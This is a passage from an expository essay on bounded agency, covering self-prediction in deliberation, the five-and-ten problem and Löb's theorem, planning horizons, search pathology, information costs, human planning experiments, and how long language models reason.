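Rabinowicz adds that the agent may have formed the probability on good evidence before it began to deliberate. If the probability does no harm, there is no reason to discard it, and it may help the agent decide what to think about. A diner who has never ordered tripe can skip its description on the menu and spend the time comparing the fish and the lamb.

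The probabilities may also affect the choice itself, as in a puzzle called Death in Damascus. A traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death is waiting in one of the two cities, and predicts people's choices correctly 90% of the time. If the traveller is 80% likely to flee, the probability that Death is in Aleppo is

$$0.8\times 0.9+0.2\times 0.1=0.74,$$

so staying seems safer. But as the traveller becomes more inclined to stay, Death becomes more likely to be in Damascus, and fleeing seems safer again. Brian Skyrms developed a theory in which an agent repeatedly raises the probability of the options that currently look better. Here it could settle at 50% for each city. Hájek points out that in theories of this kind, deliberation consists largely of revising the probabilities of one's options.

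Spohn replied to Rabinowicz that a theory of how deliberation proceeds is entirely different from decision theory, which is about what to choose. That distinction is less helpful to a bounded agent, because it also has to choose how long to deliberate and which options to consider.

### The argument from agency

Many people find the thesis plausible for a less technical reason. When an agent decides what to do, it treats the action as up to itself, but predicting the action seems to mean treating it as an event that will follow from causes, like an eclipse. Doing both at once may seem impossible.

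Hájek replies that the waiter can predict the diner's order without denying that the diner is free to choose. The diner also usually has better evidence than the waiter, who knows about past orders but not that the diner is slightly inclined towards the white wine tonight. It would be strange if the person with more evidence were the only one who couldn't assign a probability to the order.

Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction* argues that this argument misses the best version of the thesis, because ordering wine is too easy a case. Vavova borrows a harder one from Berislav Marušić. Someone is thinking of training for a marathon but has kept only 30% of their past exercise resolutions. Another person would certainly complete the training but has only a 30% chance of winning a place in the entry lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But Vavova argues that the first person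 should not see their own chances as a lottery, because keeping up the training is up to them. Seeing their chances that way would be a factual mistake and might also make them give up.

Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't rule it out. The runner should still take the 30% seriously, for instance by finding people to train with. Vavova suggests that the runner might be more confident of success than the record alone justifies, or might treat the record as weaker evidence than the lottery odds. Neither suggestion is fully worked out, and the first could lead to worse choices. In the earlier choice between a certain 4 and a risky 10, an agent that raised its estimate of its chance of choosing well from 30% to 50% would take the risky option, and would get only 3 on average if its record was accurate.

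The case also depends mostly on what the runner will do on later mornings. Levi accepts that an agent can predict its later choices, so the case gives little support to the thesis that an agent cannot predict the choice it is making.

### The transparency defence

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, try to explain why an agent might be unable to use evidence that others can use. They start from what philosophers call the *transparency* of belief. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you look out of the window rather than examine your own mind, and your answer about the weather also tells them what you believe. If they ask whether you believed yesterday that it would rain, you have to search your memory.

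They argue that present choices work the same way. In their example, a guesthouse owner asks a guest whether they will have toast today, and also whether they expect to order it today. The guest normally answers the second question by deciding whether to have toast. If the owner asks about tomorrow, however, the guest can forecast the answer from how often they order toast.

Liu and Price also reply to the objection that the thesis makes probabilities vanish for no reason. At noon a diner may think there is a 50% chance of ordering red wine that evening, but the thesis implies that this probability disappears when the diner starts to choose. They compare the diner to a detective who was 75% sure at lunchtime that the butler did it, has just found new evidence, and is still thinking it over. There may be no useful answer to how sure the detective is then. Liu and Price acknowledge that the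 detective has new evidence while the diner may only have opened the menu, and they rely on transparency to account for this difference.

Transparency explains why a prediction cannot replace a decision. A guest who learns that they order toast on 90% of mornings still has to decide what to order today. But the guest may be able to use the figure while deciding. If they are late for a train, they might take it as a reason to stop thinking and order toast.

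### Which disagreements are about words

In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) argue that much of the dispute comes from different uses of the same words. Frank Ramsey, a founder of the theory of subjective probability, defined probabilities by the gambles an agent would accept. By that definition, an agent has no probability for its present choice, because a bet on the choice becomes part of what it is choosing. Hájek uses "probability" more broadly, for any degree of uncertainty, so the betting argument does not count against his view.

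Joyce and Levi also differ partly over how to use the word "belief". In Joyce's account, an agent coming to favour A becomes more confident that it will decide on A, and this belief helps bring about the decision. Levi would call this forming an intention rather than making a prediction. Joyce also holds that a free agent may ignore evidence about what it is likely to do, which is close to Levi's position. A similar question is whether a guest and a phone that forecasts the guest's breakfast order together count as a single agent that predicts its own choice.

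Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the words in the same way, including whether an agent may use its past record while it is choosing. Joyce says it may ignore the record, Vavova says it should take the record into account, and Liu and Price hold that a deliberating agent has set such evidence aside. The answer affects how much time an agent spends on each option and how much help it looks for.

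Another disagreement is over which decision theories are acceptable. Richard Jeffrey's version of evidential decision theory gives every action a probability, and Levi thinks the thesis shows that this theory is wrong. Rabinowicz thinks a small change would fix it. The agent could start from conditional probabilities, such as the chance of sleeping badly if it drinks coffee, without first assigning a probability to drinking coffee.

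### The five-and-ten problem

Agent foundations is a field that studies idealised agents mathematically, and its researchers have found a related problem for agents that reason by proof. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. The agent knows its own program, and also knows that it will receive whatever amount it takes. It searches for a proof of this statement, P:

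> If the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0.

In a simple version of the program, the agent takes $5 if it finds a proof of P and otherwise takes $10. This rule looks sensible because $5 would be the better choice if taking $10 led to nothing. The agent can prove the second half of P, even though it seems plainly false, as follows.

1. Suppose that P has a proof and the agent's search will find it. The program then makes the agent take $5.
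2. The agent gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take $10. In standard logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. The agent can go through this reasoning itself. It can therefore prove that if P is provable, P is true.
5. By a result called Löb's theorem, P is then provable.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes $5.

Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P", it can prove P. If $\Box P$ stands for "P is provable" and $\vdash$ for "the system proves", then

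$$\text{if } \vdash \Box P\to P,\ \text{ then } \vdash P.$$

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) outlines the proof, which uses a sentence Ψ equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then P". Suppose Ψ is provable. The system can then prove both "if Ψ is provable, then P" and that Ψ is provable, so it can prove P. By the assumption of the theorem, P is therefore true. This shows that if Ψ is provable, then P, which is equivalent to Ψ. The system has therefore proved Ψ, and P follows.

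Every statement the agent proves is true in the logical sense. The second half of P is false only as a claim about what would have happened, since an agent that took $10 would have received $10. A comment in *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* attributes the problem to using a logical "if" where the agent needs a counterfactual one.

Limiting an agent's computation doesn't necessarily prevent the problem. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources, and *Embedded Agency* notes that these spurious proofs can be short. Uncertainty doesn't prevent it either, because an agent that is only 95% sure it is in this situation can still make the same mistake when it reasons about that situation.

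*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the agent is contrived, because its designer told it to look for one arbitrary statement. An agent that accepted any proof about its payoffs might first find the correct one, that taking $5 yields $5 and taking $10 yields $10, and choose $10. But its choice would then depend on the order in which it searched proofs. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) adds that an adversary could show the agent a spurious proof.

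### Proposed repairs

One repair is to make the agent take an action as soon as it proves that it won't take that action. Suppose this agent could prove P. It also knows that taking $10 pays $10, so it could prove that taking $10 would pay both $0 and $10. That is impossible, so it could prove that it won't take $10. It would then take $10, and its system would have proved something false. So if the system proves only truths, it cannot prove P.

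This rule in effect builds the weak thesis into the program, because the agent can never prove in advance that it won't take one of its options. But the rule is dangerous if the proof system is faulty. If the system wrongly proved that a robot would not drive off a bridge, the robot would drive off it. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) points out that an agent that defies forecasts also makes some forecasts of its behaviour impossible.

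*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a similar failure in agents that use probabilities instead of proofs. It considers random exploration as a repair, as in the case of Self-AIXI. An agent that takes $5 at random 1% of the time and $10 otherwise loses only five cents per choice on average. But besides the danger of traps, a random action may have different results from a deliberate one. For example, a shop that cuts its prices at random one day in a hundred may learn little about how its rivals would respond to a planned price cut.

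*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes that the agent reason about modified copies of itself. For each action, the agent imagines a copy that takes that action immediately and works out what the copy would get. The copy that takes $10 gets $10 whatever the original agent does, so the agent chooses $10. However, this method changes only the agent's own action, so in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, the agent would defect, as it would under causal decision theory. The method therefore won't satisfy anyone who thinks the agent should cooperate.

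Another approach could be to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about themselves, and presents two replacements that avoid the problem. Blocking the spurious proof still doesn't tell the agent what would happen if it took $10. Soares and Fallenstein argue that a decision theory for such agents needs a way to reason about logically impossible suppositions, such as a program giving an output that it provably does not give. They discuss two attempts, one based on graphical models and the other on proof search.

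### What the thesis would forbid a planner to do

If the strong thesis is true, a planner must not assign a probability to any option it is considering. It must also avoid other probabilities that would imply one. In an example from Hájek, a man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he thought there was a 20% chance that she would worry, he would have to accept a 20% chance that he will choose Iraq. So he can't have a probability for her worrying while he is deciding.

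Self-AIXI would break this rule. In the earlier example about enrolling on a course, its weights for the two policies imply a 50% chance of enrolling, so it would have to give up those weights while choosing. It could still keep the estimate it needs, a 90% chance of finishing if it enrols, as long as it did not derive it from the probability of enrolling.

A game theorist who accepts Levi's view would also have to be more careful with the many results that assume all players know that everyone, including themselves, is rational. Under that assumption, a player who can work out the rational move would be certain of making it, which violates the weak thesis. Rabinowicz thinks that in games where players move only once, it is usually enough to assume that each player believes the others are rational.

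Even if an agent cannot predict the choice it is making, most planning would be unaffected, because it depends on forecasts of later choices. The planner choosing between a certain 4 and a risky 10 never needs the probability that it will take the risky option. It could also still decide whether more computation was worthwhile. The chess player who expected another computation to change the preferred move with probability 0.25 was predicting what would happen if they did the computation, which the thesis allows. Under Levi's milder version, the player could even assign a probability to choosing each move, but could not use those probabilities to decide which move was better.

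## How far ahead to plan and what to leave out

An agent that can forecast its later choices still has to decide how many of them to consider. How much planning is worthwhile depends partly on what the agent gains by looking one step further ahead or considering one more factor.

### What a short horizon leaves out

Suppose that an agent can earn at most 1 at each step, and that γ = 0.9. The most it can earn in total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If it ignores everything after the first $H$ steps, the rewards it leaves out are worth at most

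$$\gamma^{H}+\gamma^{H+1}+\gamma^{H+2}+\dots=\frac{\gamma^{H}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The table compares this amount with the number of action sequences to check if the agent has three actions at every step.

| Steps considered | Most that later steps can be worth | Sequences to check |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 59,049 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 3.5 billion |
| 30 | 0.4 | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 44 | 0.1 | 10²¹ |

Each further step reduces the ignored amount by a tenth but triples the work.

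An agent can lose nearly this much. Suppose a job gives a reward of 0.01 at every step, while a training course gives nothing for ten steps and then 1 at every step. An agent that looks ten steps ahead takes the job, which is worth 0.1 in total, although the course is worth about 3.5. More patient agents need longer horizons. With γ = 0.99, an agent has to look 459 steps ahead for the rewards beyond that point to be worth at most 1% of the possible total.

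The loss is often smaller than this worst case. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari identify features of the rewards and the environment that limit the loss when the agent has an accurate model. (A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard formal model of step-by-step choice.) For example, if today's lunch has no effect on anything after today, looking further ahead can't improve the choice of lunch.

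An agent can also estimate the value of what lies beyond its horizon, as a chess program does when it stops searching and evaluates the position. If the estimate is never off by more than 1, it adds an error of at most 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, to the value of a ten-step plan. Like any forecast of future value, this estimate relies on a self-model.

### Longer horizons and inaccurate models

Limited computation is one reason to stop looking ahead. Another is an inaccurate model of the world, because a longer horizon can then make the agent's decisions worse. A model that predicts each step correctly 95% of the time gets ten steps in a row right 60% of the time, and 44 steps only 10% of the time.

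Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, compare this problem to overfitting in statistics. A very flexible curve can pass through every point in a small data set and still predict new points badly, because it has fitted the noise as well as the pattern. A planner can make the same mistake when it picks the policy that looks best in a model built from little data. Suppose each bad policy has a 1% chance of looking excellent because of an error in the model. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one bad policy looks excellent is about 10% with ten bad policies and about 63% with a hundred.

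A shorter horizon reduces the number of policies that can look best to a planner. Jiang and colleagues prove this for a planner that is given the rewards but not where its actions lead. If it ignores the future, it always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so only one policy can look best (assuming there are no ties). As the discount factor γ rises, more policies can look best, and those that already could still can. With ten states and two actions there are 1,024 policies, and for γ close enough to 1, at least 256 of them could look best under some model of where actions lead.

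They also derive a limit on how much the agent loses by planning with a discount γ that is lower than the true one, $\gamma_{0}$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{loss}\le\frac{\gamma_{0}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{0})(1-\gamma)}+\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the agent has observed each action in each state, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could look best. The first term, the loss from ignoring later rewards, shrinks as γ rises towards the true discount. The second term, the loss from errors in the model, grows with γ but shrinks with more data. The best horizon is therefore usually intermediate, and it is longer for an agent with more data.

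The formula explains the trade-off but is too loose for choosing a horizon. With ten states, two actions, a true discount of 0.99, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and 100 observations of each action in each state, its limit on the loss is over 120, but no policy can lose more than 100.

Jiang and colleagues then measured the effect in 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten states and two actions. For each problem, they created data sets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 short runs of random actions, built a model from each, and found the best policy in the model for eleven values of γ. The true discount was 0.99, but the best value for planning averaged between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. Discounts in that range give a horizon of two or three steps, compared with about a hundred for the true discount.

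Random problems probably make the best horizon look too short. Each action led to one of five randomly chosen states, so after a few steps it hardly mattered where the agent had started. In a problem like the training course, a horizon of three steps would work very badly, even if the agent had very little data.

The same pattern appeared when the model was accurate but the search was not. In the RockSample task, Jiang and colleagues let a planner simulate 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible futures before each move. The planner always earned the most reward at an intermediate search depth, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations. With few simulations, a deep search reaches each distant situation too rarely to estimate its value well.

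An agent can choose its horizon by testing different horizons on data it has set aside. Jiang and colleagues divided each data set into three parts, planned with two of them and evaluated the result on the third. This method performed almost as well as the best fixed discount at every data size, even though a small test set can be misleading.

Making the model more accurate doesn't always help either. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a learned world model, a neural network that predicts the results of actions. Their errors in predicting one step ahead differed by a factor of seven. Versions with lower error planned better at a short horizon, but at a longer one, the two most accurate versions did worse than random actions because they overshot the target. A more accurate model may make some actions stand out more, so the planner commits to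 extreme movements, which the measure it is optimising penalises only at the end. The experiment could not separate this from other explanations, and three versions on one small task are not much evidence. But it shows that a model's one-step accuracy can be a poor guide to how well an agent will plan many steps ahead with it.

### Games in which deeper search plays worse

In some games, deeper search leads to worse moves even though the program knows the rules perfectly. Nau (1982) demonstrated this in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, using a game that the computer scientist Judea Pearl had invented for studying search. The board is a grid of squares, each marked 1 or 0 at random. One player cuts the board in half vertically and throws one half away, then the other player does the same horizontally, and they alternate until one square is left. The player who moved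 last wins if that square is a 1 and loses if it is a 0.

A program that can't search to the end of the game has to evaluate unfinished positions, and an obvious way is to count the 1s that are left. Nau considered positions where one move would win with perfect play and the other would lose, so a coin toss would be right half the time. Fourteen moves from the end, a program chose correctly 60.1% of the time when it looked one move ahead, but only 50.1% of the time when it looked twelve moves ahead. If it looked thirteen moves ahead, it would always choose correctly, because it would reach positions where the count gives the exact outcome.

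The result is surprising because a deeper search evaluates later positions, where counting 1s is much more reliable. Deeper search does worse because it combines many uncertain evaluations. Suppose a position is winning only if both of the opponent's possible replies lead to winning positions, and the program misjudges each of those positions 10% of the time. It will then misjudge the original position 19% of the time. Errors sometimes cancel out, but in Pearl's game they build up over many moves faster than the evaluations improve.

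Chess programs, on the other hand, have become stronger by searching more deeply. Nau suspected that this is because a strong position in chess usually leads to other strong positions, whereas the two halves of a board in Pearl's game are unrelated. To test this, Nau kept the rules and the evaluation method but changed how the board was set up, so that each move made a position slightly stronger or weaker. Fourteen moves from the end, the program now chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it looked one move ahead and 98.1% when it looked twelve moves ahead.

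The resemblance between neighbouring positions is one factor in whether deeper search does harm. Harm is also more likely when there are many moves to choose from, or when the evaluation can take only a few different values. The problem is not limited to invented games. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found situations where looking further ahead was harmful in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, where the player slides numbered tiles into order. Deeper search can still help on the whole in a game that contains such situations.

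### Paying for information

An agent can also save computation by ignoring some of what it could know about its present situation. Ortega and colleagues treat this as a charge for departing from a default. The agent starts with a tendency $Q(a)$ to take each action $a$, and deliberation changes this to $P(a)$. The agent's choices maximise

$$\sum_a P(a)\,U(a)-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

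The first sum is the expected utility. The second measures how far the agent has moved from its default, and is zero if it hasn't moved at all. A higher β makes each unit of change cheaper. The best probabilities are

$$P(a)=\frac{Q(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_b Q(b)\,e^{\beta U(b)}}.$$

Suppose two actions have utilities of 1 and 0, and the default is to take each half the time. At β = 1, the agent takes the better action with probability $e/(e+1)$, or 73%. Its expected utility is 0.73, and subtracting a penalty of 0.11 leaves 0.62. Always taking the better action would leave 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, and keeping to the default would leave 0.5. At β = 3, the agent takes the better action 95% of the time.

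The agent's default also affects what it chooses. If its habit is to take the worse action nine times out of ten, deliberation raises its chance of taking the better one to only 23% at β = 1, and to 69% at β = 3. Such an agent can keep a bad habit because changing it would take too much deliberation.

A simple procedure produces exactly these choices. The agent draws an action from its default, accepts it with probability $e^{\beta(U(a)-1)}$ (where 1 is the highest possible utility), and otherwise draws again. With equal defaults, it considers 1.5 actions on average at β = 1 and 1.9 at β = 3. This is a randomized form of satisficing. Ortega and colleagues tried it on a million options and found that extra search helped less and less. The amount of search depends on the proportion of options that are good, so a billion options with the same proportion would take about as much.

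If the default is the agent's own average behaviour across all situations, the average charge equals the mutual information between situation and action, which measures how closely the agent's actions depend on its situation. For example, if it rains on half of all days, someone who takes an umbrella only on rainy days uses one bit of information a day, while someone who always takes one uses none. The economist Christopher Sims built the theory of *rational inattention* on this measure. In this theory, people have a limited capacity for information and choose what to use it for. A shopkeeper may leave prices alone for months because following every change in costs would take more attention than it is worth. The main difference is that Ortega and colleagues take the default as given, whereas in rational inattention the average behaviour is part of what the person chooses.

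An agent can also choose situations that will need less attention later. Van Dijk and Polani (2011), in *Look-Ahead Relevant Information*, add up the information an agent will need now and at every later step, using a recursion like Bellman's. Suppose a direct route takes 20 minutes and has ten junctions, each of which needs one bit of information, while a longer route takes 23 minutes and has two such junctions. If the driver considers a bit as bad as half a minute of driving, the direct route is equivalent to 25 minutes of driving and the longer one to 24. The driver should take the longer route if the bit counts are a good forecast of the attention each route will need.

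Bits are an imperfect measure of mental effort. Telling two similar shades of grey apart can take as much information as telling black from white, but people find it much harder. A theory that measures effort only in bits will therefore make some wrong predictions about what people overlook.

### Which future steps people inspect

Researchers can't watch people think ahead, but they can design tasks that reveal which steps people consider. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes a model by Callaway and colleagues (2022) in which planning is a sequence of decisions about what to think about next. Tests of the model used a game in which people moved a spider across a web. A route had three moves, and each of 16 points on the web hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10. Before moving, players could click on points to see their values, but each click took three seconds. They could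 click only on points next to the start or next to one they had already opened.

Players chose what to look at fairly well. They earned about 5 points more per round than random clicking would have earned, and about 0.9 points less than the best possible strategy would have earned with the same number of clicks. In 81.5% of their clicks, they followed the route that looked best so far, compared with 51.7% for random clicking. They were also more likely to stop when one route was well ahead of the next best, though they responded to this lead less than the optimal strategy would.

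A second experiment changed where the large gains and losses fell along each route. It was best to check the first step of several routes if they came at the start, and to follow one route all the way before trying another if they came at the end. Players adjusted in both cases, so they were not using one fixed rule. The rule that judges computations one at a time predicted their clicks less well than the model that planned its clicks in sequence.

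Players departed most clearly from the optimal strategy when they could click on any point in any order. If large values were equally likely everywhere, it made no difference whether players started with the first or second step of a route, but they tended to start with the first. 92.4% of their clicks were on points that directly followed one they had opened, compared with 75.5% for the optimal strategy. They started at the far end when the largest values were there. In another task, where people planned a road trip by looking up hotel prices, they rarely skipped ahead, and did so mostly when it was useful.

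This preference for working forwards did little harm, because forward planning was nearly as good. Adding the preference to the model improved the predictions but doesn't explain where it comes from. Working forwards could still be resource-rational if jumping ahead takes extra mental effort, which the experiments did not measure. The clicks may also differ from ordinary planning, since waiting three seconds is very different from having to imagine a step and remember it.

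### Planning depth and skill

van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied planning in a richer game that needs no clicking. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four by nine squares, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 10¹⁶ unfinished positions. The researchers fitted a computer model to each person's moves. The model searches promising lines of play, drops those that look bad, and sometimes overlooks a feature of the board, such as three pieces in a row.

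Thirty people played five sessions against computer opponents, and their strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. The researchers attributed 36 points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer features, while players' judgement of how much each feature mattered became slightly worse. Estimated planning depth increased by about a quarter of a move per session. Players were also moving faster by the end, so they weren't planning more deeply just by taking more time. With practice, 1,000 users of a mobile app, each with at least 100 games, also planned more deeply and overlooked fewer features. These users got better at judging features too, perhaps because they had started out worse at it.

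Longer thinking time alone did not have the same effect. In another experiment, thirty people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Van Opheusden and colleagues estimated that the players planned about 0.6 of a move deeper with 20 seconds than with 5, but they played no better. They also overlooked more features when they had more time, which may have cancelled the benefit of deeper search. A resource-rational player would either use the extra time to play better or stop thinking sooner. These players did neither, though a small improvement might have gone undetected with only thirty people.

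Players plan an estimated four to six moves ahead, which is more than they report and more than earlier studies found. The model plans later moves only loosely, and it often keeps searching after its choice has settled. When the researchers let it stop earlier, the estimated depth fell but still increased with experience. The evidence that depth increases with experience is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular depth.

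### Simplified pictures of a task

The players who overlooked three pieces in a row left out something important by accident, but people also leave things out to make planning easier. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022) proposed that people plan with a simplified picture of a task. In this theory, the best picture includes the fewest objects needed for a good plan. Someone crossing a crowded room may picture the table in the way but not the chairs along the wall.

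Ho and colleagues tested this with mazes made of walls on a grid. Participants planned a route from a start to a goal and then followed it with the walls hidden. In one experiment, they were then asked which of two positions a wall had been in. In two others, the walls were also hidden during planning, and participants revealed each one by moving the mouse over it. The theory predicted fairly well which walls people would look at and remember.

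But to know whether they can safely leave a wall out, people have to compare the plan they would make without it to the plan they would make with every wall. Finding the best simplification this way takes more work than planning with every wall, so the theory runs into a version of the regress problem.

*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people add objects to their mental model of the world only as they need them.

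1. It begins with an almost empty picture and plans a route through it.
2. It follows the route in imagination, checking the real scene one step ahead.
3. If a wall is in the way, it adds the wall to the picture and plans again from there.
4. It gradually forgets walls that it no longer needs.

If the first route happens to go left, the model may never account for a wall on the right, even one that blocks a shorter route. It can therefore miss the best plan, but it never has to evaluate different simplifications.

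Chen and colleagues reanalysed the maze experiments. The two models predicted people's memory of the walls almost equally well, with correlations of 0.95 for the new model and 0.93 for the older one. The new model was clearly better at predicting which walls people revealed with the mouse, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 in the two experiments, against 0.65 and 0.74 for the older one.

They then designed a task where the theories made opposite predictions. Participants saw a ball above a set of obstacles and predicted which of five sections of the floor it would land in. Some obstacles were in the ball's path but made no difference to where it landed. Others made a large difference, but the ball would hit them only about half the time. Participants remembered the first kind better, as the new model predicted. The older theory, in which people find the most useful simplification, predicted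 that they would remember the second kind better. The new model's predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with participants' memory, compared with −0.65 for the older theory's.

People in this task therefore used memory for objects that didn't help them find the answer. The mental picture they ended up with departs from the resource-rational prediction, but their way of thinking may still be efficient once the effort of finding a better picture is included. In simulations on 40 random mazes, Chen and colleagues found that their model had the best balance of route length, computation and memory under most assumptions about how much weight to give computation and memory. Planning with every wall was better when computation was given a lot of weight and memory little, because adding walls one at a time requires repeated planning.

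The tasks suit the new model because the scene stays still and in view, and only nearby objects matter. In a familiar town, people can probably recall the useful landmarks before they plan a route. A surgeon or an army planner, who can't always look again when something turns out to matter, may need to decide beforehand what to include.

### How long language models reason

Language models that write out their reasoning before answering face a similar choice about how much to think. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) tested whether such models reason for longer on harder problems. Each of the 3,000 puzzles listed between 3 and 16 variables and the results of several trials. Two of the variables determined the outcome by a known logical rule, and the model had to find them. The study tested two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-Thinking, and two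 related models without that training.

The models' reasoning grew longer as the number of variables or trials increased. It was longest for rules based on "exactly one of the two is true" (XOR) and its opposite. The models usually tried each pair in turn when there were few variables, but when there were more, they tended to go through the trials and rule out pairs that didn't fit.

They did this less often for XOR, where a single trial can rule out fewer pairs. Suppose five of ten variables are true in a trial with a positive outcome. If the rule is that both variables in the pair must be true, 10 of the 45 possible pairs remain, compared with 25 if the rule is XOR. The Qwen models almost never ruled out pairs in this way for XOR.

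The two reasoning models were nearly always right, while the others became less accurate on XOR puzzles as the number of variables grew. Models that had to answer immediately soon did little better than chance. So the extra computation helped, at least up to a point. Hu and colleagues conclude that resource-rational behaviour can emerge in models even if their training doesn't penalise long reasoning.

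The change of method is some evidence for this, but the growth in length is weaker. Checking ten trials takes more text than checking five, even for a program that never evaluates whether the checking is worthwhile. A model could also write twice as much as it needs on every puzzle and still write more on the harder ones. To show that a model stops at the right time, researchers would have to compare the accuracy it gains from the last part of its reasoning with the computation that part uses.

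Developers can also include the cost in training. Oh and Gobet describe a method by De Sabbata and colleagues (2024) that gives a model a reward of

$$\log\frac{\text{probability of the right answer with the reasoning}}{\text{probability without it}}-c\times\text{length},$$

where $c$ is the charge for each token, a word or part of a word. Suppose that $c$ is 0.001 and the reasoning is 300 tokens long. If it raises the probability of the right answer from 50% to 90%, the reward is 0.59 − 0.3 = 0.29. If it raises it only from 90% to 99%, the reward is 0.10 − 0.3 = −0.2, so the model would have done better to answer at once. Models trained in this way learned to write less on easy problems and more on hard ones. The reward is close to the value of computation, except that it applies to a whole chain of reasoning after the model has written it.

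More reasoning may also fail to correct a bad start. Oh and Gobet cite a finding that models lose nearly 20% in performance when they begin with a poor approach, and recover little of it by checking and revising their work. In such cases, a model might gain more by briefly comparing a few approaches at the start than by spending longer on the first.

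## Whether an agent can contain an accurate model of itself

Whatever horizon an agent chooses, the value of what lies beyond it depends on how the agent will act there. An accurate self-model would supply this information, but it may seem impossible for an agent to have one. A complete description of the agent would have to include the description itself, which would have to include another, and so on. In fact a program can contain its own full text, by a trick that also works in English:

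> Write out the following phrase, then repeat it in quotation marks: "Write out the following phrase, then repeat it in quotation marks:"

An instruction can be written so that anyone who follows it ends up with a copy of the whole instruction. Difficulty arises when an agent uses such a description of itself to predict its actions, because the prediction can change them.

### A device that defies predictions

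Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, describes a box with a green bulb, a red bulb, and a button of each colour. A predictor has to forecast which bulb will light at a certain time by pressing the button of that colour in advance. But the green button lights the red bulb, and the red button lights the green one. The forecast will be wrong even if the predictor knows the wiring, the laws of physics and the position of every particle in the universe. If $P$ is 1 for a forecast of green and 0 for red, the box produces $1-P$, so a correct forecast would need

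$$P=1-P,$$

which is false for both 0 and 1.

Philosophers call this the *paradox of predictability*. In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács traces it to Karl Popper, who in 1950 considered a machine that predicts the world it belongs to. Popper used Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which states that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a computer could list leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. He argued that, for a similar reason, a machine could not predict all its own future states, and concluded that the universe is not deterministic.

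Donald MacKay argued in the 1960s that an onlooker's forecast of a person's choice may be correct even though the person would be wrong to accept it, since accepting it would change the brain state it was based on. Michael Scriven pointed out in 1965 that a person can defy a forecast without being told it, because a person with the same information and computing power as the predictor can work out the forecast and then do the opposite.

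Popper's conclusion about the universe doesn't follow, because the box is deterministic and the predictor still fails. The box also shows that the paradox has nothing to do with human freedom. According to Syrakos, the clearest analysis is a 1970 paper by P. T. Landsberg and D. A. Evans, which showed that the paradox has no bearing on whether a deterministic world is predictable in principle.

### What the paradox proves

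Rummens and Cuypers (2010), whose analysis Takács summarises, hold that the paradox arises only if the predictor is part of the physical world, the predicted system learns the forecast, and the system then acts against it.

Suppose the predictor finds no consistent answer and presses the green button when time runs out. An observer outside the world who knew this could correctly predict that the red bulb would light. The predictor could know it too, but it couldn't report this with the buttons, because pressing the red one would light the green bulb.

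Takács objects that Rummens and Cuypers leave out the case in which the predictor and the predicted system are the same. Once the box responds to the button, its behaviour depends on the predictor's, so the two form a single system that has to predict itself. Takács concludes that no physical agent can predict itself, but this is too strong, because the forecasts failed as a result of the box's wiring and not self-reference alone. If each button instead lit the bulb of its own colour, the box and the predictor would still form a single system, but either forecast would come true.

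Syrakos similarly replies that the paradox shows only that nobody can predict something while also acting to make the prediction false. This is a good reply to anyone who uses the paradox to argue for free will or against determinism. But some agents do defy forecasts, and such an agent can't plan by relying on a definite forecast of its next action. A teenager who does the opposite of whatever their family predicts would have this problem if they also defied their own predictions.

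Syrakos also argues that a physical system can never predict itself perfectly, even if it does nothing to defy the prediction. This is plausible for a simulation of every atom, which would have to include the computer running it. A planner needs to predict much less. For example, a traveller deciding whether to buy the cheap ticket for a flight at six in the morning has to predict only whether they will get up.

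### Predicting a decision by running it

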